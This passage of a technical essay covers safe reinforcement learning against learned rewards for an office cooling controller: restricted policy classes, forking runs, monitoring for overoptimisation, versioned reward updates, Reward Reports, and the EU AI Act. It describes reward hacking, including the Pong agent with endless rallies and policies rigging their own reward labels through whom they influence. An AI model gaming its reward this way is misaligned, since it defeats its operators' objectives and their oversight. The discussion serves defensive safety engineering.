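Another way to restrict training is to let the policy choose only among controllers that engineers have already shown to be safe. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated quadcopter in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*. They prepared a table of gains, the numbers that set how strongly a controller reacts to each kind of error. The policy picks a row, and an ordinary controller uses those gains to fly the vehicle. The aim is forward invariance, meaning that a vehicle that starts inside the safe set of states never leaves it.

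In 40 simulated flights each, neither the trained policy nor one that picked gains at random broke a safety limit. The trained policy earned an average reward of −1,873 and switched gains 27 times per flight, while the random one earned −2,353 and switched 987 times. A bad reward could thus have made the flights worse without making them unsafe, which is the protection an operator would want. With no failures in 40 flights, the 95% upper confidence limit on each policy's failure rate is still about 7%, so most of the assurance has to come from the proof.

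Tsai and colleagues show that each set of gains is stable by itself, using a separate measure of error for each, called a Lyapunov function. Their proof has a gap because switching between stable controllers can still be unstable. Suppose controllers A and B each halve their own measure before a switch, but the new controller's measure can start three times as high as the old one's final value. A's measure could then fall from 1 to 0.5, B's could fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and A's could restart at 2.25. If each controller instead runs until its measure has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, A's measure restarts at no more than about 0.56, and the errors shrink.

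Tsai and colleagues make the policy hold each choice for a minimum time, but they don't prove that this time is long enough to keep the system stable. A single Lyapunov function that works for every set of gains would also prove stability.

In the office, the policy could choose among five tested settings of the baseline controller, with at least an hour between changes. At worst, it could pick the least suitable setting all summer. This restriction protects the equipment and the fresh air supply, but people could still be too warm. Like the interlock, the safe set should use desk temperatures.

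### Naming the starting policy

The permission specifies a starting policy because a reward's usefulness can depend on the policy being trained. A robot that can't yet reach the handle learns nothing from a reward given only for a fully open cabinet. A reward for approaching the handle helps at first but may later stop being the right objective.

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards by "forking" a training run. It makes several copies of a partly trained policy, trains each one briefly with a different reward, and then compares their task success. Because the copies have the same history, a difference between them is more likely to come from the rewards. The paper used only rewards written by hand or by language models, but the method would also work for rewards fitted to labels.

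On a simulated cabinet task with three candidate rewards, they forked training at four points and continued each fork for 50, 100, 200 or 400 updates. At the earliest point, none of the comparisons was reliable by their criterion. They conclude that rankings become informative once the policy is competent enough, but only five of the 16 combinations of fork point and number of updates met the criterion, and none of those was at the last point. At the third point, one reward ranked first after 50 or 100 updates and another ranked first after 400.

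In another experiment, training started with the easier reward and switched to the task reward after a short warm-up. Over eight training runs, the average peak success score was 0.389 with the warm-up and 0.215 with the direct method, which skipped it, but the runs varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.305$). Giving the direct method the extra computation used by the fork tests raised its peak to 0.339, but its final score stayed at 0.019, compared with 0.163 for the warm-up. The better case for the warm-up is therefore that the policy retained more of what it had learned. Every method reached the maximum score on a second task and failed on a third.

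This is modest evidence for any particular schedule, but it is a good reason to test before transferring a permission to a new starting policy. The office engineers could fork the named policy, train the copies on reward versions 3 and 4, and compare the desk temperatures. They should repeat this with training runs of several lengths, since a short run may favour a reward that does worse in a longer one.

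### Monitoring during training

As in the earlier simulation tests, the engineers save the policy at regular intervals and judge each saved version by the outcome measures and failure classes. They run every version on the same simulated days and record its distance from the starting policy.

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained on medical questions improved for about 240 steps on both the training score and a separate, more trustworthy score. The trustworthy score peaked at 31.2% and then fell to about 28% by step 600, but the training score kept rising to 72% and so did not reveal the problem. The gap between the two scores was already 29 points at the peak, so the point at which to stop was shown by the trustworthy score starting to fall, not by the size of the gap alone.

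*EvalStop* (2026) likewise reports that separate evaluations are a better guide to managing training runs than the reward score or the training loss. Its training curves were artificial and designed to show overoptimisation, so the result partly follows from the set-up. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in true return, but using it requires knowing how far the learned reward can be from the true one.

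| Learned reward | Outcome measures | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Improve | Training is working | Continue |
| Rises | Stay level | The reward favours something that the measures miss, or something worthless | Pause and inspect the runs |
| Rises | Get worse | Overoptimisation | Stop |
| Stays level | Get worse | A fault in the algorithm or simulator, or an exchange between good and bad behaviour that the reward scores equally | Stop and investigate |

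The checks need enough simulated days to distinguish a real change from chance. If a failure occurs on 2% of days, 200 days will contain about four cases, and a count of eight at the next check could easily be chance. With 2,000 days, a rise from 40 cases to 80 is almost certainly real.

*Better Call Reward* also tracks the correlation between learned and true rewards over a moving window. The office engineers could compute a similar correlation using the reference reward based on simulated desk temperatures. A falling correlation is a useful early warning, but a steady one is weaker evidence that the learned reward is reliable, because a rare class of failure barely affects it.

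When the learned reward and the outcome measures diverge, the engineers should stop training and keep the reward, the saved policies and the logs. They then rerun the last few saved policies on new simulated days to check that the divergence is real. If it is, they look at the days where the learned score was highest relative to the outcomes, which will often show what the policy is exploiting. Training should not resume until someone has found the cause, which may be the simulator or an outcome measure instead of the reward.

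Keeping the best saved policy from before the decline can be reasonable, but the engineers have to measure it again on days they did not use to select it. The score of the best of 20 policies will overstate its performance, partly because of luck. The policy may also contain an early form of the same failure. Adjusting the reward and continuing under the same permission is worse, because the earlier tests apply to a different reward.

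### The case against freezing the reward

The main objection to this approach is that a frozen reward model becomes outdated. During training, the policy reaches states that the labels did not cover, and the building and its occupants also change. On this view, people should keep labelling new behaviour while the policy trains, and the reward model should keep training on the new labels.

The best-known evidence is the Pong player whose rallies never ended. Its reward was fitted only to comparisons from early in training, and rewards fitted this way also did poorly in the other tests by Christiano and colleagues. Labelling mistakes can't explain these results, because a program made the comparisons from the true reward, 700 for each robotics task and usually 5,500 for each game.

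This objection is serious, but it applies most strongly to narrow data. Labels from the start of training mostly cover the behaviour of an almost untrained policy. By this stage, the office reward would have labels from the baseline controller, and possibly from the planner's simulated runs and from policies trained to exploit the reward. Those labels cover much more, but a new training run can still produce behaviour that none of them include.

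Updating the reward during policy training also has drawbacks. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that the policy must then optimise a changing target. Monitoring becomes harder because a rise in the learned score may come from better behaviour or from an updated reward that scores the same behaviour higher. Tests done before an update also apply only to the old reward. Some researchers freeze the reward for similar reasons. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, fixes each learned reward before training a policy on it, to compare rewards by how often the policies reach their goal without a collision.

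### When the policy can influence its own reward

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses a deeper problem with updating the reward model during policy training. If the policy's actions affect the labels, the policy can get more reward by changing the reward model than by doing the task better.

In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and the answer becomes the child's reward function. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to succeed at. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask. They call such a learning process riggable. An agent in such a process may even accept a guaranteed loss under every reward function it is considering to influence what it learns.

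If the parents always agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact about the world. The process is then uninfluenceable, which an operator should want.

A process can also lie between these two. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it earns points when its opponent wins. Each colour is equally likely to be the rewarded one with or without the reversal, so the agent's choice does not change the average, and the process counts as unriggable. But the agent still gains by reversing the reward, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

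The office could create a riggable process by accident. Suppose a phone app asks people to compare two half-hours whenever the temperature in their room changes by a degree. The policy controls the temperatures, so it influences who answers. If people on the third floor are easily satisfied, changing the temperature mainly on that floor would fill the new data with their favourable answers, and the refitted reward would score every room too highly.

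Armstrong and colleagues assume an agent that knows how its reward will depend on its actions and uses that knowledge to plan. An ordinary training algorithm that raises the current learned reward is much less likely to plan this way, but it can still bias the labels, for instance if people in cold rooms stop using the app. The danger is greatest when the policy acts on the live building for months while the reward model is being trained on feedback from the same occupants.

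### Versioned updates

A compromise is to update the reward only between training runs. After a run, the engineers sample simulated days from the saved policies by a rule they fixed in advance, and evaluators who can see the desk temperatures compare those days. The engineers add the new comparison labels to the old ones, fit version 4 of the reward model, and test it before they issue a new permission.

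This answers the objection by adding labels from the states that training reaches. It also removes most of the policy's influence, because training on version 3 does not reward the policy for its effects on version 4, and the policy cannot choose the evaluators or what they see. Some influence remains because the policies determine which days can be labelled. Armstrong and colleagues present a "counterfactual" method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. A simpler precaution is to include a fixed share of days from the baseline controller in every update.

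How much testing a new version needs depends on what changed. The following is a suggestion.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New training algorithm or longer training | Optimisation in simulation |
| New simulator version | Comparison with the plant, then optimisation in simulation |
| Reward refitted to new labels | Recorded data, simulation, planner calibration and a short live trial |
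| New reward input, or a moved sensor | All stages, including shadow scoring |
| First use in another season | New labels from that season, then all stages |

This process delays reward updates. If an update takes two months, the reward can be two months out of date, and the plant may have to run on the baseline controller in the meantime. Each version is also another attempt to pass the same gate, so the engineers have to allow for the extra chance of a false pass. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a plant that changes slowly and has a competent baseline controller, but they would be harder to accept for a system whose users change their preferences every week.

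### Reward Reports

After a few versions, the designers may not remember why the comfort reward excludes one room. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records such reasons. A Reward Report describes what a system optimises, why the designers chose that objective, what they expect to happen, and what evidence would prove them wrong. The designers keep updating it after deployment, as they learn how the system and its users affect each other.

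Gilbert and colleagues contrast their proposal with model cards, which describe a trained model at one moment. A series of model cards would record that version 4 replaced version 3 but not what the designers had assumed about version 3 or which observation changed their minds. The proposal's worked examples include one on traffic control.

For the office, the report could list each permission with the result that would lead engineers to withdraw it. One entry might read: "Version 3 assumes that the wall sensor is within 1 °C of the desks. A larger difference at the desk loggers would disprove this." If a logger later records a difference of 3 °C, the engineers know which permission to withdraw. Such entries take little time to write, but the report is useful only if someone is responsible for comparing them with new data.

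### Safety standards and the EU AI Act

Functional-safety standards cover equipment whose failure could hurt people. IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) is the general standard for electronic systems. It assigns each safety function one of four integrity levels, and its software part advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the upper three. It has no procedure for approving a learned reward.

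ISO and IEC addressed machine learning more directly in January 2024 with the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. The second case matches the office, where a separate interlock protects the rooms from the planner. The report also discusses reward hacking as a risk of systems that learn from their environment. But a technical report contains only guidance, with no requirements to comply with.

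The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes in its list of high-risk uses safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An office cooling controller is probably outside that list, but a policy that runs a district heating network could be on it if a fault could endanger people.

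The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Several of the Act's duties resemble parts of a permission to optimise. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, test against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand, keep logs, and make human oversight possible. The technical documentation must state what the system is designed to optimise for. The Act does not require evidence that optimising for this target leads to good outcomes, or a decision before training starts. A provider could document the comfort reward accurately and still train a policy that overheats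 the desks, although the testing and risk management that the Act requires should catch some of these cases.

Under the Act, a system that continues to learn in use also does not need a new assessment for planned changes that the provider described in the original one. Versioned reward updates might qualify. But the provider can describe only the updating procedure in advance, not which states the next version will overrate, so the engineers should repeat their own tests even where the law does not require a new assessment.
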